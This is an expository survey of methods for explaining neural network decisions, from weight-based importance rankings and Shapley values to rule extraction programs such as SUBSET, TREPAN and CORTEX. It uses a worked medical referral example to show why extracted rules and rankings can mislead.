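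The bounds err in a safer direction, by making some certain conclusions appear tentative. In the network with fever and rash, suppose the program has a value for fever but not for rash. It checks the two hidden units separately, finds that either could be off, and calculates a lower bound as if both could be off together. The referral is certain because both units cannot be off at once, but the program labels it tentative. A conclusion that passes the test holds for every value in the assumed ranges. However, the user may define the range for a continuous input such as income as a certain number of standard deviations around the average, and an applicant outside that range could still receive a different decision.

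### Rankings from weights and slopes

Another approach combines the weights along every path from an input to the output, without considering any individual case. In the formulas below, *w* is the weight from an input to a hidden unit and *v* is the weight from that hidden unit to the output.

A method that G. David Garson published in 1991 ignores the signs of the weights. It divides each hidden unit's importance among the inputs in proportion to the size of their weights:

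share of input *i* = Σₕ |*v*ₕ| × (|*w*ᵢₕ| / Σₖ |*w*ₖₕ|) ÷ Σₕ |*v*ₕ|.

The sums over *h* cover all the hidden units, and the sum over *k* covers all the inputs to one hidden unit. Julian Olden's connection-weight method keeps the signs and adds up the products:

importance of input *i* = Σₕ *w*ᵢₕ × *v*ₕ.

Suppose input p feeds two hidden units with weights of 3 and 1, and input q feeds them with weights of 1 and 1. The hidden units' outgoing weights are 2 and −4.

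| | Weight to first unit | Weight to second unit | Garson | Olden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 1 | (¾ × 2 + ½ × 4) / 6 = 58% | 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = +2 |
| q | 1 | 1 | (¼ × 2 + ½ × 4) / 6 = 42% | 1 × 2 − 1 × 4 = −2 |

Garson's method ranks p above q. Olden's method gives them importance scores of equal size but opposite sign, because the positive path through the first unit outweighs the negative path for p but not for q. Without the signs, a reader cannot tell whether the paths from an input reinforce each other or cancel out.

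In 2004 Olden, Michael Joy and Russell Death compared the two methods and several others on simulated data, for which they knew the true order of importance. Connection weights recovered that order best and Garson's method did worst. This was good evidence against discarding the signs of the weights, at least for relationships like those they simulated. But neither formula includes the activation function, so neither can detect when an input's effect depends on its own value or on another input's.

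Both rankings also depend on the units of measurement. If a bank records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the network needs income weights 1,000 times as large to make the same decisions, and income moves up both rankings. Analysts therefore have to put the inputs on a common scale first, and their choice of scale affects the rankings.

The causal index, which Baba and colleagues had proposed by then, does take the activation function into account. It is the derivative of the output with respect to an input, that is, the slope of the output when that input changes by a very small amount and the others stay fixed. For a network whose output is the weighted sum of its hidden units, the chain rule gives

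causal index of input *i* = Σₕ *v*ₕ × *f*′(*n*ₕ) × *w*ᵢₕ,

where *n*ₕ is the total that hidden unit *h* receives and *f*′ is the slope of the activation function at that point. A hidden unit that is already close to its maximum has a slope near zero, so the paths through it barely count. The index therefore has to be calculated for a particular case.

Gedeon and Turner (1993), in *Explaining student grades predicted by a neural network*, wanted to explain predictions to computer science students at the University of New South Wales. Their network predicted each student's final grade from marks during the term, without the exam that made up 60 per cent of the grade. Students could see the prediction but not the reason for it, so those with a low predicted grade couldn't tell from it what to improve. DEDEC, a later rule-extraction method, also ranks the inputs before it builds rules.

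In *Extracting Classification Rules for SARS-CoV-1 from A Neural Network*, Wei (2021) applied Gedeon and Turner's procedure to 4,000 records, divided equally among patients with SARS, pneumonia, high blood pressure and none of these. The network had 23 inputs, which expressed each measurement as degrees of "slight", "medium" or "high", and it classified every test case correctly. For each diagnosis, Wei calculated the causal index at a typical case, which was the average of all the cases that switch that output on. For high blood pressure, the medium levels of the two blood pressure readings had the steepest positive slopes, which would reassure a doctor.

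The rules that Wei built from these inputs agreed with the network in only 57.6 per cent of cases. Wei blames the coding of the measurements. A low value for "slight" can mean that the pressure is normal or very high, so one slope cannot represent its effect. The slopes were also tiny, with the largest around 0.001. The network probably classified such a typical patient with near certainty, so small changes to the inputs could make little difference.

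### When no single change matters

Larger changes can also reveal nothing, for a similar reason. Levey describes sensitivity analysis, in which the user changes one input, reruns the network and checks whether the output has changed meaningfully. In case A, removing each finding in turn gives these results.

| Finding removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | refer |
| b | 8 | refer |
| c | 9 | refer |
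| d | 10 | refer |

The decision is overdetermined. Changing any single factor would not reverse it, because the remaining factors are enough to produce it. A doctor who tests only single changes might conclude that none of the findings mattered, although the unit would not refer a patient who had none of them.

Removing findings in combination distinguishes a from the others. Removing a and any one other finding reverses the decision, but if a stays, the doctor would have to remove all of b, c and d to reverse it. These tests do not distinguish b, c and d from one another. Only the score does, with drops of 3, 2 and 1 respectively.

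Overdetermination is often a sign of a robust system. Gallant's network for the lemonade plant diagnoses a hydrogen fault even if both hydrogen gauges read normal, as long as the other readings fit that fault. He included several overlapping measurements because any one of them might be wrong. But the more evidence there is for a diagnosis, the less likely it is that changing one reading will show which readings the diagnosis depends on.

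### Shapley values

The SHAP method is based on Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where players who work together must divide what they earn. For a network, the players are the input factors and the earnings are the change in the score or decision between a baseline case and the actual one. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the factors could switch, one at a time, from their baseline values to their actual ones.

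In symbols, let *N* be the set of all *n* factors and let *F*(*S*) be the output when only the factors in *S* have their actual values. The Shapley value of factor *i* is

Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*F*(*S* with *i*) − *F*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that does not contain *i* and |*S*| is the number of factors in it. The first bracket is the share of all the orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*.

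For case A, the baseline is a patient with no findings, and *F* is 1 for referral and 0 for no referral. Four findings can be added in 24 orders. In each order, exactly one finding raises the score from below 6 to 6 or more, which changes the decision to referral.

| Finding | What is already present when it tips the decision | Orders | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b; c; d; b and c; b and d; c and d | 12 | 1/2 |
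| b | a; c and d | 4 | 1/6 |
| c | a; b and d | 4 | 1/6 |
| d | a; b and c | 4 | 1/6 |

Each combination in the second column accounts for two orders. For example, c and d can arrive in either order before b changes the decision and a comes last.

Unlike single changes, Shapley values give every finding some credit for an overdetermined decision. They rank b, c and d equally, even though b has three times the weight of d, because each has the same number of chances to change the decision. If *F* is the score instead of the decision, the values are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the same as the weights, so b ranks above d. In case B, where only a and b are present, each receives half the credit for the decision, which matches the earlier result that both are necessary.

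The ranking also depends on the baseline. Suppose d is so common that a typical patient has it, and the baseline patient has d but none of the other findings. Then d gets a value of 0 because both patients have it. The baseline score is now 1, so a alone is enough to reach the threshold, and so are b and c together. The values become 2/3 for a, 1/6 for b and 1/6 for c. The patient and the unit have not changed, but d has dropped from joint second place to no importance.

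Calculating the values exactly also takes a lot of computation. A network with 13 inputs, like Levey's, has 8,192 combinations to evaluate, and one with 40 inputs has more than a trillion. Programs for large networks therefore usually approximate the values, which can add errors. Researchers also dispute whether an average over all these orders measures importance in any sense a user would recognise.

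### One network, several rankings

The network with inputs p and q is small enough to compare most of these methods directly. Suppose its hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. With no constants, the score is

2 tanh(3p + q) − 4 tanh(p + q).

In the case to be explained, p and q are both 1 and the score is −1.86. The baseline is p = q = 0, which gives a score of 0.

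| Method | p | q | Ranking by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson's shares | 58% | 42% | p first |
| Olden's connection weights | +2 | −2 | equal |
| Causal index at p = q = 1 | −0.27 | −0.28 | almost equal |
| Change in score due to each input, with the other at 1 | −0.33 | −0.80 | q first |
| Shapley values for the score | −0.70 | −1.16 | q first |

The methods differ on the direction of p's effect as well as the order of the inputs. Olden's method gives p a positive importance, but raising p from 0 to 1 lowers the score whether q is 0 or 1. The positive sign is correct for very small values of p and q. As p grows, the first hidden unit soon reaches its limit and adds almost nothing more, while the second keeps lowering the score. The calculations are all correct, but they measure different things, and only the last two compare the actual case with a specified alternative.

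This example is artificial, but a single program gave Levey's loan applicant two different rankings, and two methods gave different short lists of important inputs for Wei's patient records. For high blood pressure, the causal index selected blood pressure readings. Wei then used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates, to find two inputs that would be enough for a network to classify every test case correctly. It selected a medium level of diastolic blood pressure and a slight temperature at 8 p.m. A decision tree reproduced all of the resulting network's answers, while the rules based on the causal index reproduced 57.6 per cent of their network's answers. Because the networks differ, these percentages do not compare the methods fairly. Even perfect fidelity does not guarantee a sensible explanation, since Wei found the tree's rules unconvincing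 too and wanted other relevant measurements to be considered.

A user who receives a ranked list needs to know which output it explains, what each factor was compared with, and whether the method changed factors one at a time or in combination. If several combinations of values are each sufficient for the decision, the user also needs to know which ones.

Levey's program can search for such combinations without starting from a particular applicant. It goes through the inputs one by one, trying a low, a medium and a high value for each and also leaving it unknown. With 13 inputs there are about 67 million possible paths, but the search abandons a path as soon as the decision is settled. The program discards a rule if its conclusion would still hold with one of the conditions unknown. One rule it found for the loan network contains six values that guarantee approval whatever the other seven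 inputs are. Each rule gives only the values and the decision, not how much each input contributed.

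## How rules are extracted from a trained network

Someone who has to approve a whole network, rather than check one of its decisions, needs rules that cover all or nearly all cases. Researchers extract such rules in two main ways. Decompositional methods derive rules from the weights of each unit, then chain them together. The rules can be exact for a single unit, but extracting them takes a lot of computation when the network has many links. Pedagogical methods don't use the weights. They generate inputs, run the network on them, and fit rules or a decision tree to the outputs. This works on any model, but the rules are based only on the inputs tried.

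### Searching the weights

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) compare an older way of reading the weights, which they call SUBSET, with their own replacement. SUBSET assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off, so a link carries its whole weight or nothing. For each hidden and output unit, it looks for sets of incoming links whose weights are enough to switch the unit on, regardless of what the other links carry. It tries single links first, then pairs, then larger sets. Each set it finds becomes a rule, and SUBSET finally deletes any rule that only adds conditions to a shorter one.

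The referral unit has weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1 for the findings a, b, c and d, and a threshold of 6.

| Findings in the set | Sets to try | Sets that guarantee referral |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | none |
| Two | 6 | a and b (8); a and c (7); a and d (6) |
| Three | 4 | b, c and d (6); the other three only extend a pair |
| Four | 1 | all four, which extends the sets above |

That leaves four rules: a and b; a and c; a and d; or b, c and d. Together they match the unit on all sixteen combinations of findings, so their fidelity is 100 per cent.

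A unit with four links has 15 sets of links to try, and each further link roughly doubles the number. A unit with 30 links has more than a billion. Negative weights require a second search. For every set of positive links that reaches the threshold, the program must also find the negative links that would bring the total back below it.

Programmers therefore limit the search. In an early version published in 1988, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules to about 300 in each of their test problems, but with either limit the rules are no longer exact.

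### Grouping similar weights

Many of SUBSET's rules are variations on one idea. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit has links of equal weight from B, C and D, and a negative link of the same size from E. SUBSET produces four rules for this unit, which together are equivalent to the single rule "IF at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E hold THEN A". A rule that requires at least M of its N conditions to hold is called an M-of-N rule. Towell and Shavlik's method searches for such rules directly.

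| Step | What the program does | Effect on the referral unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Group | Puts links with similar weights together | a stays alone; b, c and d form a group |
| 2. Average | Gives every link in a group the group's average weight | 3, 2 and 1 all become 2 |
| 3. Eliminate | Drops groups that do not affect whether the unit switches on | Both groups stay |
| 4. Adjust | Retrains the thresholds while the weights stay fixed | 6 still works |
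| 5. Write | Turns the unit into one weighted rule | Refer if 5a + 2 × (number of b, c and d present) ≥ 6 |
| 6. Simplify | Replaces the weighted sum with M-of-N rules, if five or fewer are enough | Two rules |

Under the two rules, a patient is referred if they have *a* and at least one of *b*, *c* and *d*, or if they have all three of *b*, *c* and *d*. Averaging the weights changes some scores but none of this unit's decisions.

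| Findings present | Original score | Score after averaging | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 5 | 5 | do not refer |
| a and at least one other | 6 to 11 | 7 to 11 | refer |
| Fewer than three of b, c and d, without a | 0 to 5 | 0 to 4 | do not refer |
| b, c and d, without a | 6 | 6 | refer |

The rules are exact, and there are half as many as SUBSET produces, but b and d are interchangeable in them even though b has three times the weight.

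Averaging would cause errors if the threshold were 5. Then b and c would be enough for referral (3 + 2), but b and d would not (3 + 1). After averaging, both pairs score 4 and no new threshold can separate them, so the rules must get at least one combination wrong. The result also depends on how close two groups must be for the program to join them. Towell and Shavlik stopped joining groups when the closest two were more than 0.25 apart. On the referral unit's scale, the cut-off distance between group averages must lie between 1.5 and 3 to group b, c and d without including a.

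They tested both methods on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, among 106 sequences. The second was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous genetic material, in 1,000 sequences. They built both starting networks from rules in the biological literature, so every hidden unit began with a name and a meaning. The M-of-N method needs such a network and assumes that training does not change the meanings much.

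| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of SUBSET's rules | 87% | 86% |
| Fidelity of M-of-N rules | 99% | 93% |
| Number of SUBSET rules | 322 | 364 |

For promoters, the M-of-N method reduced a network of 3,000 links to nine rules. One of them requires at least three of five specified nucleotides (DNA letters) to appear at set positions, whereas the biologists' original rules required every letter to match. Towell and Shavlik admit that the new rules are "somewhat murky". They judged comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions and by reading the rules, but did not ask biologists.

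These fidelity figures come from the network's training examples, and fidelity is much lower on the examples the network got wrong. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network in 95 per cent of the cases it got right but only 31 per cent of those it got wrong. On promoters, they agreed in only 10 per cent of the cases it got wrong. An expert who consults the rules because a decision looks mistaken will therefore usually find that they give a different answer from the network's.

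On new examples, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks for promoters and slightly more accurate for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik's explanation is that extraction removes weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. When they changed the training to reduce this overfitting, the rules lost an advantage they had shown over earlier promoter networks. This explanation is plausible and supports using the rules in place of the network, but it also means that the rules don't fully describe what the network does.

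### Fitting a tree to the network's outputs

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, removed the need for meaningful hidden units. Their program, TREPAN, begins by labelling the training examples with the network's decisions instead of the true answers. It then grows a decision tree, always extending the branch where an extension could raise fidelity most. It estimates this potential as

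share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity for those cases).

Suppose 40 per cent of cases reach one branch and the tree already agrees with the network on 90 per cent of them. That branch's potential is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If 10 per cent of cases reach another branch and the tree agrees with the network on 50 per cent of them, the potential is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN extends the second branch first.

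Ordinary tree-building programs run short of training examples in the lower branches of the tree. TREPAN generates more by drawing a random value for each input, within the branch's limits, and running the network on the result. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. The values follow each input's distribution in the training data, but TREPAN draws each input separately, so it may generate impossible cases, such as a three-year-old who has smoked for thirty years. The network still produces an output for such a patient, and TREPAN may use up some of the tree's tests reproducing that output.

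A test can have M-of-N form, which means that at least M of its N conditions must hold. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and keeps adding others, sometimes raising M as well, as long as this separates the decisions better. Three tests would be enough to reproduce the referral unit. The tree would first test for a, then require at least one of b, c and d if a is present, or all three if a is absent. TREPAN stops extending a branch when it is almost certain that nearly all the cases there get the same decision. In the experiments, it stopped growing the tree at 15 tests.

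Craven and Shavlik compared it with C4.5, a standard program that builds a tree directly from the data. They measured accuracy and fidelity on examples they had kept out of training.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in tree, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
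| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests, but an M-of-N test contains several conditions, so the number of tests understates their complexity. When each condition is counted separately, TREPAN's heart-disease tree has 20.8 and C4.5's has 17.5.

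A fidelity of 94.1 per cent means the tree and the network disagreed on about 18 of the 303 heart patients. On the promoter data, the tree matched the true answers more often (87.6 per cent) than the predictions of the network it was supposed to describe (85.7 per cent).

### Changing one finding at a time

In 1994, Pop, Hayward and Diederich proposed RULENEG, a method that extracts rules from a network by reversing the inputs of real cases one at a time. As Duch explains in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, the program picks a case that its existing rules do not classify correctly. It reverses each input in turn while the others keep their values, and makes that input a condition of the new rule only if the decision changes. With n inputs, this takes n extra runs of the network for each case, while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ.

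For the referral unit, the result depends on how much evidence the patient has.

| Findings present | Reversals that change the decision | Rule | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (case B) | a; b | IF a and b THEN refer | yes |
| a, b and c | a | IF a THEN refer | no, a alone scores 5 |
| a, b, c and d (case A) | none | refer, with no conditions | no |
| None | none | do not refer, with no conditions | no |

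Case A is overdetermined, so negating any single finding doesn't change the network's decision. The resulting rule therefore has no conditions and refers everybody. This is wrong for a patient with no findings, so RULENEG creates a second rule from that patient. No single finding is enough for referral, so the second rule has no conditions either, and it refers nobody. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a set of rules as contradictory if no network could obey all of them, and no network could obey both of these.

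The fault lies in restoring each finding before testing the next, which Levey's search for minimal premises does not do.

### Proving a rule by contradiction

TREPAN and RULENEG test a limited number of cases, so neither can guarantee that a rule holds for all the others. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes validity interval analysis, a method that can. It gives every unit in the network a range of possible outputs. To test a rule, it restricts the inputs to the values the rule allows and assumes that the network reaches the opposite decision. It then works forwards and backwards through the layers, using linear programming (a standard way to find the largest or smallest value that linear constraints permit) to remove the parts of each range that the weights make impossible. If no possible value remains for some unit, the opposite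 decision cannot occur, and the rule is valid.

The backward pass can settle cases that Levey's bounds leave open, such as the patient in the fever-and-rash network who has a fever but may or may not have a rash. Validity interval analysis proves the rule IF fever THEN refer as follows:

1. Assume that a patient has a fever and the network does not refer.
2. Both hidden units must then be off, because either one leads to referral.
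3. Given the fever, the first unit is off only if there is no rash, and the second is off only if there is one. No patient fits both requirements.

Thrun's program also uses these proofs to find rules. It starts with one case, widens the range of values allowed for the inputs a little at a time, and checks each wider rule. He tried this on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, where the rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit its table. For one position, the program started with an upper and a lower limit on each of the five joint angles, removed eight of these ten limits, and proved that the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at 90.5 degrees or less and the third at 27.3 degrees or less. This rule alone covers 17.1 per cent of all positions.

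Few rules were so general.

| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The later rules apply close to the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Each rule covers a box-shaped region and the boundary is curved, so no finite number of rules can cover the whole space. The method can also fail to prove a valid rule because it analyses each layer of weights separately. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that every network has a compact and accurate set of rules.

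### Deeper networks

A program that extracts rules from a deep network unit by unit has to carry them through every layer, and the number of rules can grow at each one. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduces ECLAIRE, which uses the hidden layers in parallel and combines the results into a single set of rules. Its running time grows polynomially with problem size, while SUBSET's grows exponentially. On six tasks, ECLAIRE produced fewer and more faithful rules than earlier layer-based methods.

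Later papers compare their systems with ECLAIRE, but they do not always measure the same thing. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports that its best rules were 94 per cent accurate, compared with 91.8 per cent for ECLAIRE's rules and 96.3 per cent for the network. It treats the small gap between its rules' accuracy and the network's as evidence of high fidelity, but two classifiers can be about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Here the network was wrong in 3.7 per cent of cases and the rules in 6 per cent, so they could have disagreed in anything from 2.3 to 9.7 per cent of cases. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which builds networks from polynomials, measures agreement directly and reports a fidelity of 91.8 per cent on data from a gamma-ray telescope.

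In *CORTEX*, the largest recent comparison, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) ran their method of the same name and five other extractors 100 times on each of eight datasets. CORTEX fits a decision tree to the network's outputs, weighting errors on rare classes more heavily so that the rules also cover those classes. These are the averages, excluding TREPAN, for a network with two hidden layers on a dataset of 1,000 credit cases.

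| Method | Fidelity | Number of rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxREN | 33.1% | 2 | 9.5 |
| REFNE | 65.1% | 570 | 1.9 |
| C4.5-PANE | 86.2% | 205 | 9.0 |
| CORTEX | 87.5% | 12 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 100% | 38 | 6.9 |

Across all eight datasets, CORTEX's fidelity ranged from 83.6 to 99.9 per cent, and it extracted between 10 and 53 rules on average. A person could read a dozen rules of four or five conditions, so these smaller rule sets are an improvement on SUBSET's 300 rules.

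The fidelity figures need some caution, though. The ordinary tree scores 100 per cent on every dataset, apparently because Kopanja and colleagues fitted and scored the rules on the same cases. A tree that memorised the network's decisions would score just as well, so a bank cannot use these figures to estimate how often the rules would match the network for its next applicant. TREPAN's results also look wrong. It averages between 1,505 and 1,530 rules on all eight datasets, with almost the same spread each time, which suggests that the software kept adding rules to the same list across runs.

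On the abalone data, which has 29 classes, CORTEX's rules gave the same class as the network in 84.1 per cent of cases, but the network classified only 27 per cent of test cases correctly.

Kopanja and colleagues find that simpler rule sets tend to do worse on the other measures, including fidelity. That trade-off may partly depend on what the rules are built from. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) studies networks that classify items using the links between them, such as papers that cite one another. It builds general rules from explanations of individual decisions, and each explanation contains only what that decision needs. On the Cora dataset, this method produced 77 rules with a fidelity of 90.7 per cent, while a competing method produced 318 rules with a fidelity of 78.6 per cent. On PubMed, it produced 31 rules with a fidelity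 of 99.9 per cent, compared with 153 rules and 69.7 per cent for the competitor.

### Clinical data

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) extracts rules from deep networks that classify breast cancers into subtypes. It can merge these rules with others from tree-based models, and clinicians can check the combined set against their own knowledge and adjust it. The adjusted rules may be medically better, but they no longer purely describe the network.

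Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (*From MLPs to Logic*, workshop paper, July 2026) fitted an ordinary decision tree to each of two clinical networks, turned each tree's branches into rules, and then looked for rules they could discard.

| Task | Network accuracy | All extracted rules | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

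The four remaining breast-cancer rules average six conditions each. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but don't report it, so it is unclear whether the four rules match the network's decisions more closely than the fourteen did or only make better diagnoses.

They also ranked the rules, and the order depended on the method. Removing Rule 3 from the breast-cancer rule set cut its accuracy from 89 to 36 per cent. Removing Rule 5 raised accuracy slightly, so by this test Rule 5 was harmful. But when they scored each rule by the importance of the measurements in it, they kept Rule 5.

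*NeuroRule* (2026) used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate rules, to produce rule sets for three clinical benchmarks. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on cases similar to the training data. They were more accurate on cases unlike the training data, and the paper suggests that the rules had captured the data's underlying principles. This resembles Towell and Shavlik's 1993 result and raises the same difficulty. When the rules are right and the network is wrong, a doctor cannot use the rules to find out why the network made its decision.

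### Where extraction still fails

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules from a finished network always leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap." This is too strong as a general claim, since SUBSET's four rules reproduce the referral unit exactly and each of Thrun's rules is proved. But SUBSET's search becomes impractical for large units, and Thrun's 10,000 rules still left 15.6 per cent of the arm's positions uncovered. The paper proposes instead to design the network so that a logical formula can describe it exactly. A hospital that already uses an ordinary network would have to replace it to benefit.

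Images are harder still, because a single pixel means little to an expert and a rule may need many conditions. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) repeated an earlier study that extracted rules from image networks, including one for handwritten digits. It selected the best rule for each feature of the images, but even these were so long that the paper prints only their first and last clauses.

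## Why extracted rules leave out the order of the factors

SUBSET's four rules reproduce every decision of the referral unit, but a doctor who has only the rules cannot work out that b has three times the weight of d. More faithful extraction would not help, because fidelity is already 100 per cent. Part of the order is lost because of the logical form of a rule. Whether the rest is lost depends on how the program searches for rules and which cases it searches.

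### What a conjunction can hold

IF a and b THEN refer is the same rule as IF b and a THEN refer. The word "and" means that both conditions must hold, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes. The rule also applies in the same way to case A, with a score of 11, and case B, with a score of 8, so it doesn't show how far each score is from the threshold.

Suppose b and d exchange weights:

5a + 1b + 2c + 3d ≥ 6.

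This unit refers the same patients as the original. Finding a with any other finding still scores at least 6, and so do b, c and d together. Finding a alone still scores 5, and any two of the other three score at most 5. Any set of rules that is exact for one unit is therefore exact for the other, although b and d have swapped places in the ranking by weight. Rules that reproduce only the decisions cannot show which of b and d has the larger weight.

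Rules lose even more information about measurements, because a condition such as "systolic blood pressure above 140" holds equally for a reading of 141 and a reading of 190. *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding* (Duch, Setiono and Żurada) describes fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to a degree, which removes the sudden jump at the boundary. If a patient's pressure counts as high to degree 0.6 and the temperature to degree 0.9, a common method multiplies the two, so a rule that requires both holds to degree 0.54. But the 0.9 measures how well the temperature fits the word "high", not how much the network relied on the temperature.

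An M-of-N rule explicitly leaves out the order of the factors, since any M of its conditions will do. This also keeps rules short, because one requiring at least five of ten conditions replaces 252 separate conjunctions. Giving each condition its own weight could restore the differences, but Duch and colleagues point out that a weighted M-of-N rule can become equivalent to a perceptron, which is a single network unit. For the referral unit, the weighted rule is the original formula. That formula contains the ranking, and people can read it because it has only four findings and no hidden units.

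### What the search rewards

El Mekkaoui and colleagues list five measures of the quality of extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency between training sessions, comprehensibility (usually the number of rules and conditions) and the share of cases covered. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) lists others from the literature, such as how far the rules overlap and how much effort it takes to check their conditions. None of these measures depends on the order of the conditions within a rule, so a program can print the conditions in any order without affecting its scores.

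The printed order of the factors often comes from the search. Some programs of the SUBSET type try the largest weights first, as *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* explains, and Negro (2024) also sorts a unit's weights to narrow the search. On the referral unit, such a program would find "a and b" before any other rule and might well print a first. The printed order would then match the order of the weights, but only by accident, and the reader couldn't know that it did.

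REFNE, one of the five extractors that Vilone and Longo compare, instead picks an input at random and checks whether one of its values always leads to the same decision. If no single input gives a rule, it tries pairs and then sets of three. On the referral unit it would have to try pairs, and if it also picks those at random, any of the three pairs that guarantee referral could come first.

### Surplus conditions and missing factors

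Adding a condition to a valid rule never makes it invalid. In case A, a and b were enough for referral, so "IF a, b, c and d THEN refer" is also valid, but a doctor who reads it may think that the referral needed d. Measuring fidelity would not reveal this mistake. Eight of the sixteen combinations of findings lead to referral, so eight rules that each specify all four findings would reproduce every decision.

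Trees can produce surplus conditions that are more misleading. Duch and colleagues note that rules taken from a decision tree never overlap and share their conditions hierarchically. Suppose a tree tests a, b, c and d in that order, and a patient has only a and d, for a score of 6. The path through the tree gives this rule:

IF a is present, b is absent, c is absent and d is present THEN refer.

The rule includes the absence of b and c only because the tree tests them before d, and "a and d" is valid without those conditions. A doctor could wrongly infer that their absence counted in favour of referral, when either finding would have raised the score.

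Removing every surplus condition can instead leave out an important factor. The rule "b, c and d" guarantees a score of 6, which is enough to settle case A, and all three conditions are necessary to guarantee that result. Yet the rule omits a, the finding with the largest weight. A program that minimizes the number of conditions would choose a and one other finding. But if a is the result of a biopsy and the other three are answers to simple questions, a program that accounts for the burden of checking each finding might choose "b, c and d". The rule gives a sufficient reason for the referral, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that a did not matter.

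### When two findings occur together

When inputs are correlated, two rules can list different factors and perform almost equally well. Suppose a clinic has records of 100 patients, none of whom has d.

| Findings present | Patients | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 40 | 10 | refer |
| a and b | 5 | 8 | refer |
| a and c | 5 | 7 | refer |
| a alone | 20 | 5 | do not refer |
| b and c | 20 | 5 | do not refer |
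| None | 10 | 0 | do not refer |

In 90 of these patients, b and c are either both present or both absent. The rule "IF a and b THEN refer, and otherwise do not" misses only the five patients with a and c but not b, so its fidelity is 95 per cent. Replacing b with c gives a rule with the same fidelity. A program looking for a single short rule could print either, perhaps depending on which column comes first in the data, so one doctor could learn that b matters and another that c does.

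If all sixteen combinations were equally common, either rule would have a fidelity of only 75 per cent, which would justify searching for more rules. Because b and c are correlated, the program can stop early. Generating artificial patients with b but not c would break the correlation, but it would mean testing the network on patients who may hardly ever occur.

Rule sets with similar scores can look very different. For a breast-cancer dataset, *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) compares a set of two rules that is 96.28 per cent accurate, a set of four that is 96 per cent accurate and a set of seven that is 95.5 per cent accurate. The first two sets average three conditions per rule, and the third averages 1.75. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity to one network, so they show only that quite different rules can diagnose about equally well.

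### The first test in a tree

A decision tree seems to offer a ranking, because some factor has to come first. But many programs choose the first test by its information gain, which measures how well the test separates the decisions in the sample. The calculation starts with the entropy of a group of patients. If the network refers a share *p* of the group, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

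Entropy is 1 when the network refers exactly half of the group and 0 when every patient gets the same decision. A test's information gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy of the groups it creates, weighted by group size.

When all sixteen combinations are equally common, the referral unit refers half of the patients, so the entropy is 1. A test for a splits the patients into two groups, and the unit refers seven out of eight in one and one out of eight in the other. Both groups have an entropy of 0.544, so the gain is 0.456. A test for b creates groups with five and three referrals out of eight, and its gain is only 0.046.

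Now let a become more common, while b, c and d are each still present in half of the patients, independently of everything else.

| Share of patients with a | Gain from testing a | Gain from testing b, c or d | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.456 | 0.046 | a |
| 90% | 0.178 | 0.075 | a |
| 98% | 0.041 | 0.111 | b, c or d |
| 100% | 0 | 0.138 | b, c or d |

The weights are the same in every row. In the last row, every patient has a, so splitting on a gives no information gain. The tree refers anyone with b, c or d and does not test a, and its decisions are correct for every patient in the sample. A clinic that admits only patients with a fever could easily obtain such a tree, and its doctors might conclude that the network ignores fever.

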